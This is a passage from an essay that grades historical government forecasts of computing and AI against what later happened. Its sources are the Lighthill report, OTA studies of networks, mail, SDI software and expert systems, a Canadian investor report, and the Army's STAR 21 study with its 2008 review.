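- **B, building robots.** Lighthill called this a "bridge" between the other two. It covered machines that coordinated hand and eye, and also programs that played chess, solved puzzles or conversed about toy blocks.

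He thought that categories A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. Category B was worth funding only if it helped the other two, and in his view it didn't. Michie disliked the scheme, but Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar diagram for the council in 1964, with two areas of research joined by a bridge marked with a question mark.

### The combinatorial explosion

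Lighthill's main technical argument was about the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If it has *n* options at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, there are *n*ʳ possible sequences. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means examining nearly 3,000 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could look less than two moves further ahead.

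Programs therefore need heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which options to examine. Lighthill observed that the successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of a single subject. He concluded that much of the intelligence belonged to the programmer, and that possibilities would overwhelm a program with broad knowledge. He applied the argument even to the program he most admired, by Terry Winograd at MIT, which could discuss blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose extending it to a much wider subject.

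The American AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. Michie's reply listed several such methods. One of them, alpha-beta pruning, lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move, and at best it roughly doubles how far ahead the program can look. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that nobody could yet know how much progress better heuristics would bring.

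Sutherland's answer seems right. The explosion rules out blind search, but it doesn't show that good shortcuts are impossible. Lighthill had some reason to doubt that people could write enough of them by hand. He gave little weight to the possibility that programs would learn them from data, because the learning programs he knew of could recognise only very small spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

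### Lighthill's forecasts

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and declined to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, so his forecasts have a clearer time horizon than ALPAC's. Some of the claims below describe the state of the art and give no date for a prediction, but they clearly implied something about the future.

| Claim in 1972 | Verdict in the late 1990s | Verdict in December 2026 |
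|---|---|---|
| It is unrealistic to expect a general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge in the 20th century. | Right | Still right for its period; language models came about twenty years later. |
| The 1970s are too early for tutoring programs that converse about a useful body of knowledge. | Right | Still right for its period; language models now do this. |
| AI will split into separate applied and biological fields. | Largely right | Partly reversed, since one model now does many kinds of task. |
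| Recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". | Wrong; banks and post offices had machines that read it. | Wrong |
| The outlook is poor for versatile, commercially valuable machine translation. | Partly wrong; companies sold it, but the output was rough. | Wrong |

Lighthill was most accurate on the most important question, all-purpose machine intelligence. Scientists had written to him that it was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He doubted both predictions, and both proved wrong. He was less accurate about particular abilities, where he took poor results in 1972 as a sign that the problem was close to hopeless.

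Lighthill recommended chess as a test of whether he or the optimists were right. The best programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. He gave no date by which this might change and no figures on how fast the programs had been improving. McCarthy had made a more specific commitment, a £250 bet due in 1978, which he lost when David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the strongest program of that year.

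McCarthy also wrongly expected that programs would need to recognise patterns of play, as well as search better, to reach master level. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, reached master strength in 1983 mainly by searching very fast. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, two months before Lighthill's 25 years were up.

Deep Blue fits Lighthill's account of chess programs quite well, since it combined great speed with rules that chess experts had helped write for judging positions. His account stopped being true of the best programs in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program.

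### The replies

The critics mainly objected that Lighthill's three categories left out their subject. McCarthy wrote that the categories omitted AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving in general, whether in animals or machines. Sutherland proposed that category B should stand for "basic" research. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions.

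Some researchers agreed with Lighthill, at least in part. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepted most of his conclusions and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh shared Lighthill's doubts about the technology but valued AI programs as precise theories of how people think. Sutherland criticised Lighthill but wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, an assessment unlikely to encourage the council to spend more. McCarthy called the field "only moderately successful" and regretted that some colleagues had published confident timetables based on general schemes that then failed.

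The central disagreement was whether there were general principles of intelligence to discover, or only separate applications. Lighthill's view mostly held up for the next two decades. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s each depended on detailed knowledge of one subject, as he had said successful programs would. Since then, a general method, training large neural networks on data, has overtaken specialised programs in one field after another.

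Neither side predicted the later success of neural networks. Lighthill thought they might help to explain memory and classification, but he put them in category C, as models of the brain, and didn't suggest that they might become a technology. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers wanted to work out how to represent knowledge before trying to make programs acquire it, whereas neural networks later did both at once. Longuet-Higgins predicted that "for some time to come" programs expressing theories of the mind would be more valuable than mathematical models of the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of his doctoral students in those years, was already working on neural networks.

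### Did the verdicts make themselves come true?

If a funder acts on a pessimistic verdict, the field may stall for lack of money, which would make the reviewers look right even if they were wrong. One way to check the verdict is to look at countries where it had less influence.

Hutchins writes that ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. But he adds that people sometimes exaggerate its effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. Other projects continued after it, at Wayne State University until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the government had spent only $12 to $13 million on American machine translation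 research, rather than the committee's figure of $20 million.

Research continued in Europe, Japan and Canada, but it too produced only rough or narrowly specialised systems in the 1970s. The near-term forecast would therefore almost certainly have come true even without the cuts. The cuts may have delayed later progress, but probably not by decades, since the methods that eventually worked needed much faster computers and far more digital text than anyone had in 1966. Hutchins thinks the main damage was an American insularity that held back the country's work on other languages.

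Forecast and outcome were more directly linked in Britain, because Lighthill was writing to the body that provided the funding. He predicted that failures in category B would lead to a "progressive loss of prestige" and eventually to less funding, and he acknowledged that the body's decisions could strongly influence the future of British AI. In June 1973 he also argued his case on television against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, in the BBC's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973). The programme's title described the general-purpose robot as "a mirage".

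The overview to the online edition of Lighthill's report attributes to it a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. Lighthill still defended his report in a letter that year, quoted by Agar, claiming that it had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

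The United States offers a rough test of that claim. Michie estimated that the American effort in 1973 was at least twenty times Britain's, yet it hadn't produced a general-purpose intelligence by 2000 either. American funders also cut AI budgets in the 1970s, which weakens the comparison, but they spent heavily again in the 1980s and still didn't produce one. Lighthill's forecast about the technology would probably have held even if he had never written it. His forecast that category B would lose prestige and money is much weaker evidence of foresight, at least for Britain, because his own report helped cause that loss.

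## The US Office of Technology Assessment on networks, software and AI

The US Office of Technology Assessment awarded no research grants, unlike the agencies that ALPAC and Lighthill advised, so its forecasts were less likely to be self-fulfilling. Congress usually asked it about broader subjects, such as privacy or the future of the postal service, and it made forecasts about computers as background. Its main reports on computing appeared between 1981 and 1995, and their accuracy varied widely by subject.

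### How the Office made a study

An Office of Technology Assessment study normally began with a request from a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, then had to approve the project. Two House committees requested *Information Technology R&D* (1985) because they worried about foreign competition and about how the break-up of the AT&T telephone monopoly would affect research.

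Twelve staff members worked on the 1985 report at one time or another, two of them on loan from other federal agencies. They bought papers from eleven contractors, including the firm of Joseph Coates, who had written the 1976 definition of technology assessment. The 16-member advisory panel, chaired by the Stanford economist Roger Noll, included people from IBM, AT&T, RCA and several universities.

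The staff also held workshops with specialists. The AI workshop, on 31 October 1983, included Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, and Ronald Ohlander, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded most American AI research. More than 70 outsiders reviewed the work or contributed to it in other ways, including staff of the British and French embassies.

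The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment decided the final wording of the report. The office stated that neither the panel nor the board necessarily endorsed it, whereas members of an academy committee have to reach a consensus. Staff control probably made it easier to publish blunt judgements. But the procedure was slow, and the report came out 16 months after the AI workshop.

The Office of Technology Assessment's reports set out options instead of recommending one. Its *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982), for example, gave Congress six possible roles for the Postal Service, ranging from delivering messages that other companies had printed to taking part in an all-electronic service.

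### The 1981 forecasts

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) is mainly about policy, but one chapter forecasts the technology 10 to 15 years ahead. Most of these forecasts are specific enough to check.

| Forecast in 1981 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 1990 most computers, even small ones, will be on a network at least part of the time. | Many office machines were, but most home computers weren't until the later 1990s. | Right development, too early |
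| Small computers will become common in homes and businesses in the 1980s. | Businesses bought them in huge numbers; about 15 per cent of American homes had one in 1989. | Half right |
| By 1990 a computer will perform a billion operations a second. | NEC's SX-2 supercomputer passed this speed in 1985. | Right, and early |
| Bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetic regions, may replace disks in the long term. | Manufacturers gave it up, and disks kept improving. | Wrong, but hedged |
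| Some experts expect a voice-driven typewriter by the end of the decade. | DragonDictate went on sale in 1990; users had to pause between words. | Nearly right |
| Large commercial systems for continuous speech are not likely soon. | They reached ordinary buyers in 1997. | Right |
| Computers that write programs from a plain description are "far in the future". | Language models began to do this well in the early 2020s. | Right |

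The Office was good at ranking problems by difficulty. It expected progress on recognizing isolated words before continuous speech, and on tools for programmers before programs that wrote themselves. Its dates were less reliable and sometimes inconsistent. In the summary of one report, it predicted that a room-sized computer of the late 1960s would "soon" fit in a desk drawer, but in the technical chapter it put this in the late 1990s. Under the lexicon that Mullins's team used, "soon" means within five years, so a grader would get two different forecasts from the same report.

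Lewis (2005) gave an earlier verdict on the report in *Computer-Based National Information Systems*, a short student essay written at MIT. He found the report's list of concerns "amazingly accurate" but thought the Office had failed to see what individuals would do with personal computers. He also found it disturbing that computer crime, unequal access to information and the protection of software appeared only in a list of secondary issues.

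The complaint about personal computers is only partly fair. The Office predicted that more people without training would use computers directly, and it described owners of home machines connecting to distant databases. But it pictured them mostly as customers looking up information that companies and agencies had collected. Lewis is right that it underestimated how inventive these users would be. His point about crime is also good, and it shows a weakness in counting omissions. The Office mentioned computer crime, so a strict grader can't call it an omission, but a reader in 1981 would have learned little about it.

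### The mail that was supposed to disappear

The clearest failure among these forecasts came from the most elaborate method. In 1982 the Office used computer models to estimate how much mail the Postal Service would lose to electronic messages and payments. It distinguished all-electronic messages from hybrid mail, which the sender transmits by computer, a post office prints, and letter carriers still deliver.

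The model started with the existing mail, divided it into categories such as bills, advertising and greeting cards, and assumed that the total would grow by 2 per cent a year if nothing replaced it. For each category, the analysts estimated what share could ever become electronic, when the change would reach 5 per cent of that share, and how fast it would grow from there. They used a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A simple version that starts at 5 per cent is

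*s* = 1 / (1 + 19*e*^(−*kt*))

where *s* is the fraction of the suitable mail that has switched, *t* is the number of years since the fraction was 5 per cent, and *k* is roughly the initial annual growth rate. The Office assumed growth of 40 per cent for messages between households and organisations, starting in about 1987. With *k* at 0.4, half of the suitable mail switches in a little over seven years and about 90 per cent by 2000. For letters between households the analysts chose 20 per cent, because both sides need a terminal. If half of all households have one, only a quarter of the possible pairs can write to each other.

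Here are the resulting projections of all mail delivered by the Postal Service, including hybrid mail, beside the actual figures.

| Year | Projection, 2% underlying growth | Projection, 3% underlying growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 116 billion | 125 billion | 140 billion |
| 1990 | 118 billion | 134 billion | 166 billion |
| 1995 | 106 billion | 127 billion | 181 billion |
| 2000 | 89 billion | 111 billion | 208 billion |

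The Office of Technology Assessment thought that mail volume would probably peak within ten years, and that "under any plausible scenario" the Postal Service would handle 70 to 110 billion pieces in 2000. It handled nearly twice the upper figure that year, and volume didn't peak until 2006, at about 213 billion. The Office stated this forecast confidently, even though it had warned elsewhere in the report that its models were very sensitive to their assumptions and were not meant as a prediction.

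The analysts expected electronic mail too early, but this explains only part of the error. The Postal Service carried 110 billion pieces in 1981. If that volume had grown by 3 per cent a year and no messages had become electronic, it would have reached about 193 billion in 2000, still less than the actual figure. The analysts also wrongly treated computers almost entirely as a substitute for paper. Computers made it cheap to keep address lists and to print and sort personalised advertising mail. Advertising mail roughly tripled between 1980 and 2000. The analysts tested a case in which hybrid mail created extra traffic, but they didn't consider that computers might increase ordinary mail.

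The Office also had a warning that its model might underestimate growth in mail. The model started from 1977 figures and estimated about 100 billion pieces for 1981, when the actual number was 110 billion. The Office raised all its results by 10 per cent, which corrected the starting point but did not change the assumed growth rate, even though mail had grown by more than 4 per cent a year since 1977.

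The forecast for hybrid mail also failed. The Office expected 7 to 17 billion pieces a year after 20 years. The Postal Service had started its own version, E-COM, in January 1982. According to The Postal Record (2023), it dismantled the service in 1985 because too few businesses used it. The Office had at least lowered the electronics company RCA's earlier estimate of 25 billion. It also saw that private firms were putting most of their research into all-electronic messages, and correctly expected these to overtake hybrid mail well before 2000.

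The Office's forecast of postal employment was also wrong, because the number of workers depended on the number of letters. It expected 20 to 25 per cent fewer workers in 2000 than in 1980, but there were about a third more. GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service’s Work Force* had warned in 1981 of a possible significant reduction by 2000, for much the same reasons. The agreement between the two bodies was weak evidence because they shared an assumption about email.

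A later assessment, FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013), was much more favorable. It cites the 1982 report as proof that the government had known for at least 30 years that email would disrupt the post. That looked reasonable in 2013, after several years of falling mail volume, but in 2000 the report would have looked wrong even about the direction of change. Judged from 2026, the Office was right that letters would eventually decline but badly wrong about when. Its main projection was that first-class mail would fall to about 45 billion pieces in 2000, but volume did not reach that level until about 2024.

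### Did the Office foresee the Web?

The Office expected ordinary people to go online. In 1981 it described electronic publishing, banking, library searches and two-way services in the home, and thought many of these would arrive through a modified telephone or television set. In 1982 it predicted that services displaying text on a television would start to take a share of advertising by about 1985. Two newspaper companies, Knight-Ridder and Times Mirror, tried to sell such services in the United States and closed them in 1986.

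The Office returned to networks several times between 1989 and 1995. *High Performance Computing and Networking for Science* (1989) examined plans for a national network that would connect researchers to one another and to supercomputers. *Critical Connections* (1990) covered communication much more broadly, including its effects on business, politics and culture, with particular attention to who would be left out. *Advanced Network Technology* (1993) described federal experiments with links that carried a billion bits a second. *Electronic Enterprises* (1994) covered commerce over networks.

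Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web in March 1989, at the CERN physics laboratory, and made it public in 1991. It spread quickly after 1993, when the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that displayed text and pictures on the same page. By the time of the Office's last network reports, anyone in the field could see the Web growing, so mentioning it no longer required foresight.

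The earlier reports anticipated the uses of the Web better than its form. The Office expected people to shop, deal with government and look things up over a national network, and they do. But like most experts at the time, it concentrated on faster links and on services planned by large organisations. The Web worked over ordinary telephone lines, and anyone with a connected computer could publish a page without permission from a telephone company or a government agency. *Critical Connections* was right to treat the network as a matter for all of society when much of Washington still saw it as equipment for scientists.

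### Software that nobody could test

The Office of Technology Assessment was consistently pessimistic about software, and mostly right. In 1981 it predicted that hardware would improve much faster than the programs running on it, that software would become the main cost of a computer system, and that reliability and security would improve slowly. Lewis thought that the Office, in worrying about a "software bottleneck", underestimated the market's ability to find solutions. He has a point about small computers, since a company could write one good word processor and sell it to millions of people. But large custom-built systems, such as those for air traffic control, continued to run years late and far over budget.

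The hardest case was President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Its software would have had to track thousands of objects, pick out the warheads and assign weapons to them within minutes. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985 because he thought no one could ever trust such a program. Other panel members believed a less centralised design would make the problem manageable.

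The Office sided largely with the sceptics in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). It judged that the missile defence system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Engineers normally make large programs reliable by using them, finding errors and correcting them. But nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test, and a real attack would leave no time for corrections.

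The forecast was conditional, like many in policy reports, and it could not be tested because the United States never built the system. It would also have been hard to grade, because "significant" has no numerical threshold. The nearest evidence comes from much smaller defences. In February 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia made it miss an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Newer systems have intercepted many missiles in combat, but they have had years of use and repair, which the Office thought a shield against a single massive attack would lack. The Office's argument still looks sound, although no event has confirmed it.

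### What the 1985 study said about AI

The Office's fullest treatment of AI in these years takes up 21 pages of *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, a chapter of the 1985 report that also claims conventional sequential computers were nearing their speed limit. AI was fashionable at the time. Companies spent $66 million to $75 million on AI products in 1983, and market researchers predicted sales of $2.5 billion to $8.5 billion by the early 1990s.

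OTA's analysts wrote that people often exaggerated what AI could do, and that recent successes and fear of foreign competition were "encouraging irrational expectations". They asked whether AI could meet the hopes of industry and the armed forces or would lead to "expensive failures" that cast doubt on the whole field. They also worried that companies would hire away the few people able to do basic research. In the three most commercial branches of AI, the leading universities had about 60 faculty members and produced about 30 new PhDs a year, half of whom went into industry.

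The warning about failures is phrased as a question, so it wouldn't count as a forecast under Mullins's rules. That seems too strict, because the analysts gave detailed reasons for expecting trouble. They pointed out that researchers had repeatedly promised electronic brains within a few years, and that the researchers' methods had become impossibly slow whenever programs had to handle more information or more realistic situations.

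They then explained the methods of the day, nearly all of which involved people writing down knowledge as symbols:

- **Rules** paired a condition with an action, such as turning on a furnace if the temperature fell below 65 degrees Fahrenheit.
- **Semantic networks** linked concepts, so that a program could work out that a parakeet is a bird and therefore has the properties of birds.
- **Frames** listed the features that a thing of a certain kind ought to have.
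- **Scripts** listed the usual events in a familiar situation. A restaurant script had customers order, eat and pay.

A program could draw conclusions from such statements but contained no other knowledge. The analysts called this "surface knowledge", which left out the principles behind the rules and the common sense that children learn from experience. Larger collections of knowledge also led to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had emphasised.

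These limits were clearest in expert systems. *Selected Case Studies* lists the conditions for a successful one: recognised experts had to exist, the task had to take them between a few minutes and a few hours, they had to be able to teach it to a beginner, and it could not require common sense. A program needed fewer than 2,000 rules to run at a reasonable speed, and most were still slower than a competent person. Only four of the ten well-known expert systems in one table were in routine use, and MYCIN, a program for treating infections, was not among the four.

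The analysts expected only gradual improvement over the next decade, and thought that expert systems would need fundamental breakthroughs to become much more useful. They also said that existing technology could not produce a machine that understood a large vocabulary in continuous speech from any speaker, although better chips should bring "some progress" within ten years.

### DARPA's $600 million plan

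The largest investment in AI was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which planned to spend $600 million over five years and demonstrate new military systems within ten. Its three main goals were self-driving vehicles, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help commanders manage a battle. OTA's analysts expected the programme to roughly quadruple federal spending on AI and related hardware.

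The Office rejected the common comparison of such programmes to the building of the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. It argued that those projects had mainly faced engineering problems, while Strategic Computing needed "basic scientific breakthroughs, neither the timing nor nature of which can be predicted". Even Ohlander, of DARPA, told the workshop that some of the goals were extremely ambitious. The army wanted a vehicle that could cope with camouflage, obstacles and enemy fire, but at the time an experimental robot cart at Stanford could cross a simple environment at three to five metres an hour, stopping every metre to analyse a picture.

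The doubts proved justified within a few years. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Lisp Machine Inc., one of the three manufacturers named in the case study, went bankrupt that year. Companies found that expert systems cost too much to maintain, and investors lost interest in AI. The Office had described this sequence quite well, including the damage to the field's reputation, but hadn't said when it would happen.

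DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. The programme did not produce the broad machine intelligence it had promised. Its test vehicle could follow a road by camera but had trouble with shadows and changing light. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never became standard equipment in fighters. DARPA's spending on AI did have some useful results. Military planners used a scheduling program called DART to move supplies for the Gulf War in 1991, and the agency funded much of the progress in speech recognition.

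One complication is that some of the sceptics later had power over the budget. The analysts had cited Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician, on AI's history of disappointments, and he had attended their workshop on computer design. In 1987 he was running DARPA's computing office and cut its spending on AI. His cuts can't explain why shadows confused the vehicle or why expert systems were hard to maintain, but they probably made the slump deeper.

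The breakthroughs eventually came. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, and companies now run driverless taxis in several cities. This fits the Office's forecast, because the Office had said that nobody could schedule the necessary discoveries but had not called them impossible.

### One paragraph on learning

The case study covers machine learning only briefly, a weakness that matters more today than it did in 1985. The definition of AI on its first page includes the ability to learn from experience, but the section on machine learning is a single paragraph, mostly about rules of thumb and how a program might generate new ones. The analysts conclude there that existing techniques could not support a body of knowledge that kept changing. Elsewhere they mention research on acquiring knowledge automatically, and they call machines that learn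 by organising their own experience "speculative".

They do not mention neural networks, which is a large omission, since today's AI is built on them. A thorough survey of AI could have included a sentence or two about them, because Frank Rosenblatt had built a simple learning network in the late 1950s, and in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a widely read paper that revived interest in the subject.

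The eventual dominance of neural networks would have been much harder to predict. The paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to adjust the weights in a network with several layers, appeared in 1986, a year after the case study. Even then, the networks were small and had little commercial use. The Office's advisers came from the leading AI laboratories, where most people worked on symbolic methods, so the Office would have tended to hear about those methods. Official interest changed quickly, and DARPA commissioned its own study of neural networks in 1987.

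Two of the forecasts were right partly for reasons the analysts had missed. The analysts expected better chips to improve speech recognition. In 1988 SPHINX, a Carnegie Mellon University program, recognised continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Faster hardware helped, but so did a statistical method that learned from recordings. At the same university, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van using camera images. Learning from data was beginning to solve problems that DARPA had hoped to solve largely with hand-written knowledge.

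Language models have since overcome most of the obstacles in the case study, without the better ways of writing down knowledge that the analysts thought necessary. They learn facts, grammar and a good deal of common sense from enormous amounts of text. They also adapt their answers to different readers, which the analysts considered a mark of a truly intelligent machine. Vision has improved in a similar way, although even the best models still misinterpret some images that people find easy.

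In their least successful technical argument, the analysts mistook a limit of one method for a limit of AI, as Lighthill had. They wrote that the time needed to process a sentence rises exponentially as a program's vocabulary grows, and that the same explosion limits how broad a general AI system can be. This was a fair description of programs that search through stored symbols, but a transformer doesn't work through all the possible combinations of meanings. In the standard design, its computation grows with the square of the text's length, which is demanding but far slower than exponential growth.

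### A Canadian report for investors

Eight months after the American study, the Canadian government published a technology assessment of expert systems with a very different purpose. Letendre (1985) wrote *Expert Systems* for the Department of Regional Industrial Expansion, whose Technology Assessment Directorate was responsible for promoting new technology. He writes in the foreword that the report is "aimed primarily at investors", and also at software firms looking for new business.

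Letendre was far more enthusiastic. He predicted "explosive growth" in the number of expert systems and called them "the new Gutenberg revolution". He reported a forecast that world sales would rise from $16 million in 1983 to $1.24 billion in 1990, an average of 86 per cent a year, and that the whole AI market would reach $4 billion. The consultancy Arthur D. Little expected $11 billion. He also noted that each new study usually raised the figures of the earlier ones, apparently without seeing this as a reason for doubt.

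Letendre wrote that sales of expert systems would grow by 86 per cent a year over the next five years, but that is the average for 1983 to 1990. Most of the growth in his table comes before 1987, and the table implies about 16 per cent a year after that. An investor who bought shares in 1987 because of the 86 per cent rate would have been badly misled, even if every figure in the table had proved correct.

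Both governments' reports draw partly on the same source, taking market figures from an article in the trade magazine *Electronics* of 3 November 1983. Neither government made its own estimate of demand. The American analysts said that many experts would disagree with the article's broad definition of AI, and that their own advisers were wary of exaggerated claims for expert systems. They still printed the forecasts and reported the forecasters' view that AI's commercial potential was "exploding".

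Letendre acknowledged that very few expert systems were in regular use, and wrote that they "have no idea of their own limitations". His list of their faults is as long as the American one and often more vivid. A program that diagnosed lung disease did not encode the fact that the lungs are inside the body. MYCIN would never prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug stains the teeth, and it could not take into account that saving the child's life might matter more.

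The reports differed mainly in their conclusions. Both described programs that were narrow, expensive and hard to build, but the Office inferred that many projects would disappoint, while Letendre expected the number in routine use to change drastically within two or three years. He was partly right in the short term. Simple systems on ordinary personal computers did spread, as he had predicted, and by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had about 100 in use. But the boom ended within a few years, and the Office's warning would have been more useful to his investors.

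Letendre did, however, say more about machine learning than the Office did. He described several experimental programs that derived their own rules, including one that learned to diagnose plant diseases from data on symptoms. He saw that extracting knowledge from human experts was the bottleneck, and wrote that in the long run a system might deduce rules from examples or "directly read books on the subject". He gave no date and didn't explain how a machine could do this, but language models now get much of their knowledge in roughly this way.

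## A National Research Council forecast for the US Army, graded sixteen years later

Government bodies seldom pay for reviews of their old forecasts, but in 2008 the US Army paid for a review of a study it had commissioned from the National Research Council twenty years earlier. The study covered computing and AI in some detail, and the Army's reviewers graded it item by item, so we can compare the official grades for its AI forecasts with what happened later.

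### Nineteen reports

In March 1988 the Army's assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition asked the National Research Council which technologies would matter most to ground warfare over at least the next 30 years. Armies plan this far ahead because a major weapon often takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science, as Alexander Kott explained in *War on the Rocks*. The Council had advised the Army on similar questions before, in *Applications of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Risk and Improve Effectiveness* (1983), which has a 48-page appendix on the state of the art and predictions for robotics and AI.

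The new study was much larger. More than a hundred experts held over a hundred meetings and wrote 18 reports. A committee drawn from the panels summarized them in a nineteenth, the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992), and recorded significant disagreements in notes. (STAR stands for Strategic Technologies for the Army.) Army staff briefed the panels, but the conclusions were the Council's.

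Eight technology panels each forecast what would be available within 10 to 15 years in one field, such as computing, electronics or materials. A ninth panel looked 30 years or more ahead and gave its "best guesses" about broad trends in research.

The forecasts are awkward to grade because they involve different dates. Technology expected within 10 to 15 years should have been available by about 2007, but the panels had in mind equipment that soldiers would have by 2020, and most of the computing panel's dated forecasts are for 2020.

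### What the panels expected of computers

The National Research Council's computing panel described a battlefield of 2020 with "millions of computer systems and components", from tiny processors inside weapons to mobile command centres. Soldiers would be able to connect to a fast network from anywhere in the field.

The panel placed most of AI on a list of technologies that the Army should only monitor, because it expected civilian research to lead. It thought that by 2020 expert systems would "begin to approach a general problem-solving capability", though they would still be restricted to one class of problems. It expected programs to understand report-length texts on well-defined subjects, but reliability would remain the main difficulty, so people would use them mostly where someone could check the output. Software would still be hard to design, although subject specialists, rather than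 programmers, would produce most of it.

In its most original forecast, the panel argued that planners should picture military robots as land mines rather than mechanical foot soldiers. These "smart mines" would gradually acquire better sensors, weapons and ways of moving, and they would be useful because an army could afford large numbers of them. The panel also expected walking and running robots to be in use by 2020. It predicted that commanders would have a "battle control language", as easy to use as a spreadsheet, that turned broad orders into instructions for each unit.

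Three panels disagreed about neural networks. The computing panel credited them with "some spectacular successes in pattern recognition" but saw no convincing argument that resembling a brain would make them more intelligent than other programs. The electronics panel thought they "could bring revolutionary changes to military systems" if someone invested enough in special chips. The optics panel expected that, in the long term, networks built from optical components would recognise targets and understand speech.

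Near the end of the main report, the National Research Council lists nine technologies as the most likely to change ground warfare. The list includes software for managing battles but not neural networks or machine learning.

### A grade of C

In 2008 the Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, wanted to know how good the predictions had been. To answer him, Lyons, Chait and Willcox of the National Defense University, a US military college, interviewed senior Army scientists for *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008). Nineteen people at the Army Research Office judged the long-term trends, and specialists, mostly from Army laboratories, judged the eight fields. The assessment sorted 104 items into five categories and gave each section a letter grade from A to F.

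| Category | Entries in the reviewers' lists | Examples from computing |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Speed of computers, human-machine interfaces |
| Progress underestimated | 6 | Memory, distributed processing |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | Neural networks, automatic target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | Battle control language, neural networks (again) |
| Missed | 22 | The internet, wireless communication |

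The entries add up to 106 because a few subjects appear twice. The panels got about a third of their forecasts roughly right (28 of 84). Counting omissions as failures lowers the figure to about a quarter. Most of the gradings described earlier ignored omissions, so this review is unusually strict. The panels also showed a clear bias towards optimism, overestimating progress more than four times as often as they underestimated it.

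Lyons and colleagues gave the study an overall grade of C. The 19 section grades average 2.4 on a scale where a B is worth three points and a C two, so the study narrowly missed a B. Computing and AI got a C, electronics a B and manufacturing a D.

In computing, the reviewers thought the panels had been right about battlefield networks, satisfactory on natural language and speech, and too cautious about distributed processing, which means splitting a job among several computers. The panels had predicted that memory chip capacity would grow nearly a hundredfold between 1989 and 2000. The reviewers accepted the timing but found that prices had fallen much further than expected. They also found that expert systems had "not progressed as predicted" and that neural networks had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army".

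The reviewers considered the World Wide Web, and the huge growth in personal computers connected to it, the most serious omission. The criticism is fair, though the computing panel came closer than it suggests. The panel predicted "massively distributed worldwide networks" and, under another heading, described "hypermedia" for moving between text, photographs and video. But it did not combine the two ideas, and it thought of networks mainly as military equipment. By 2008, American soldiers in forward areas were using blogs to share their experience.

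### How far to trust the grades

Only two people, Lyons and his colleague Al Sciarretta, graded the computing section. Most of the interviewees saw extracts from the summary volume instead of the full technology forecasts, which run to about 675 pages. The reviewers didn't explain what separated a B from a C, so another team could easily have reached different grades from the same evidence.

The summary volume's chapter on technology mentions information security, information overload and massively parallel computers, all of which the reviewers listed as missed. In it, the computing panel warned that enemies would attack computers with viruses and that commanders might receive more information than they could absorb. The panel also wrote that parallel designs seemed to be "the only promising route" to continued growth in computing power. The electronics panel estimated that a computer would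 need about a hundred very fast processors to perform a trillion operations a second. The first machine to reach that speed, in 1996, used more than 7,000 ordinary Intel processors, so the panel was right about parallelism but expected much more exotic chips.

The reviewers mainly asked whether the Army was using a technology, which is a narrow test. By the late 1990s, for example, banks were using neural networks to read more than a tenth of American cheques. The reviewers also wrote that RISC, a way of designing processors around a small set of simple instructions, "came and went". This was wrong even in 2008, when nearly every mobile phone had a RISC processor, and the design has since spread to many laptops and data centres.

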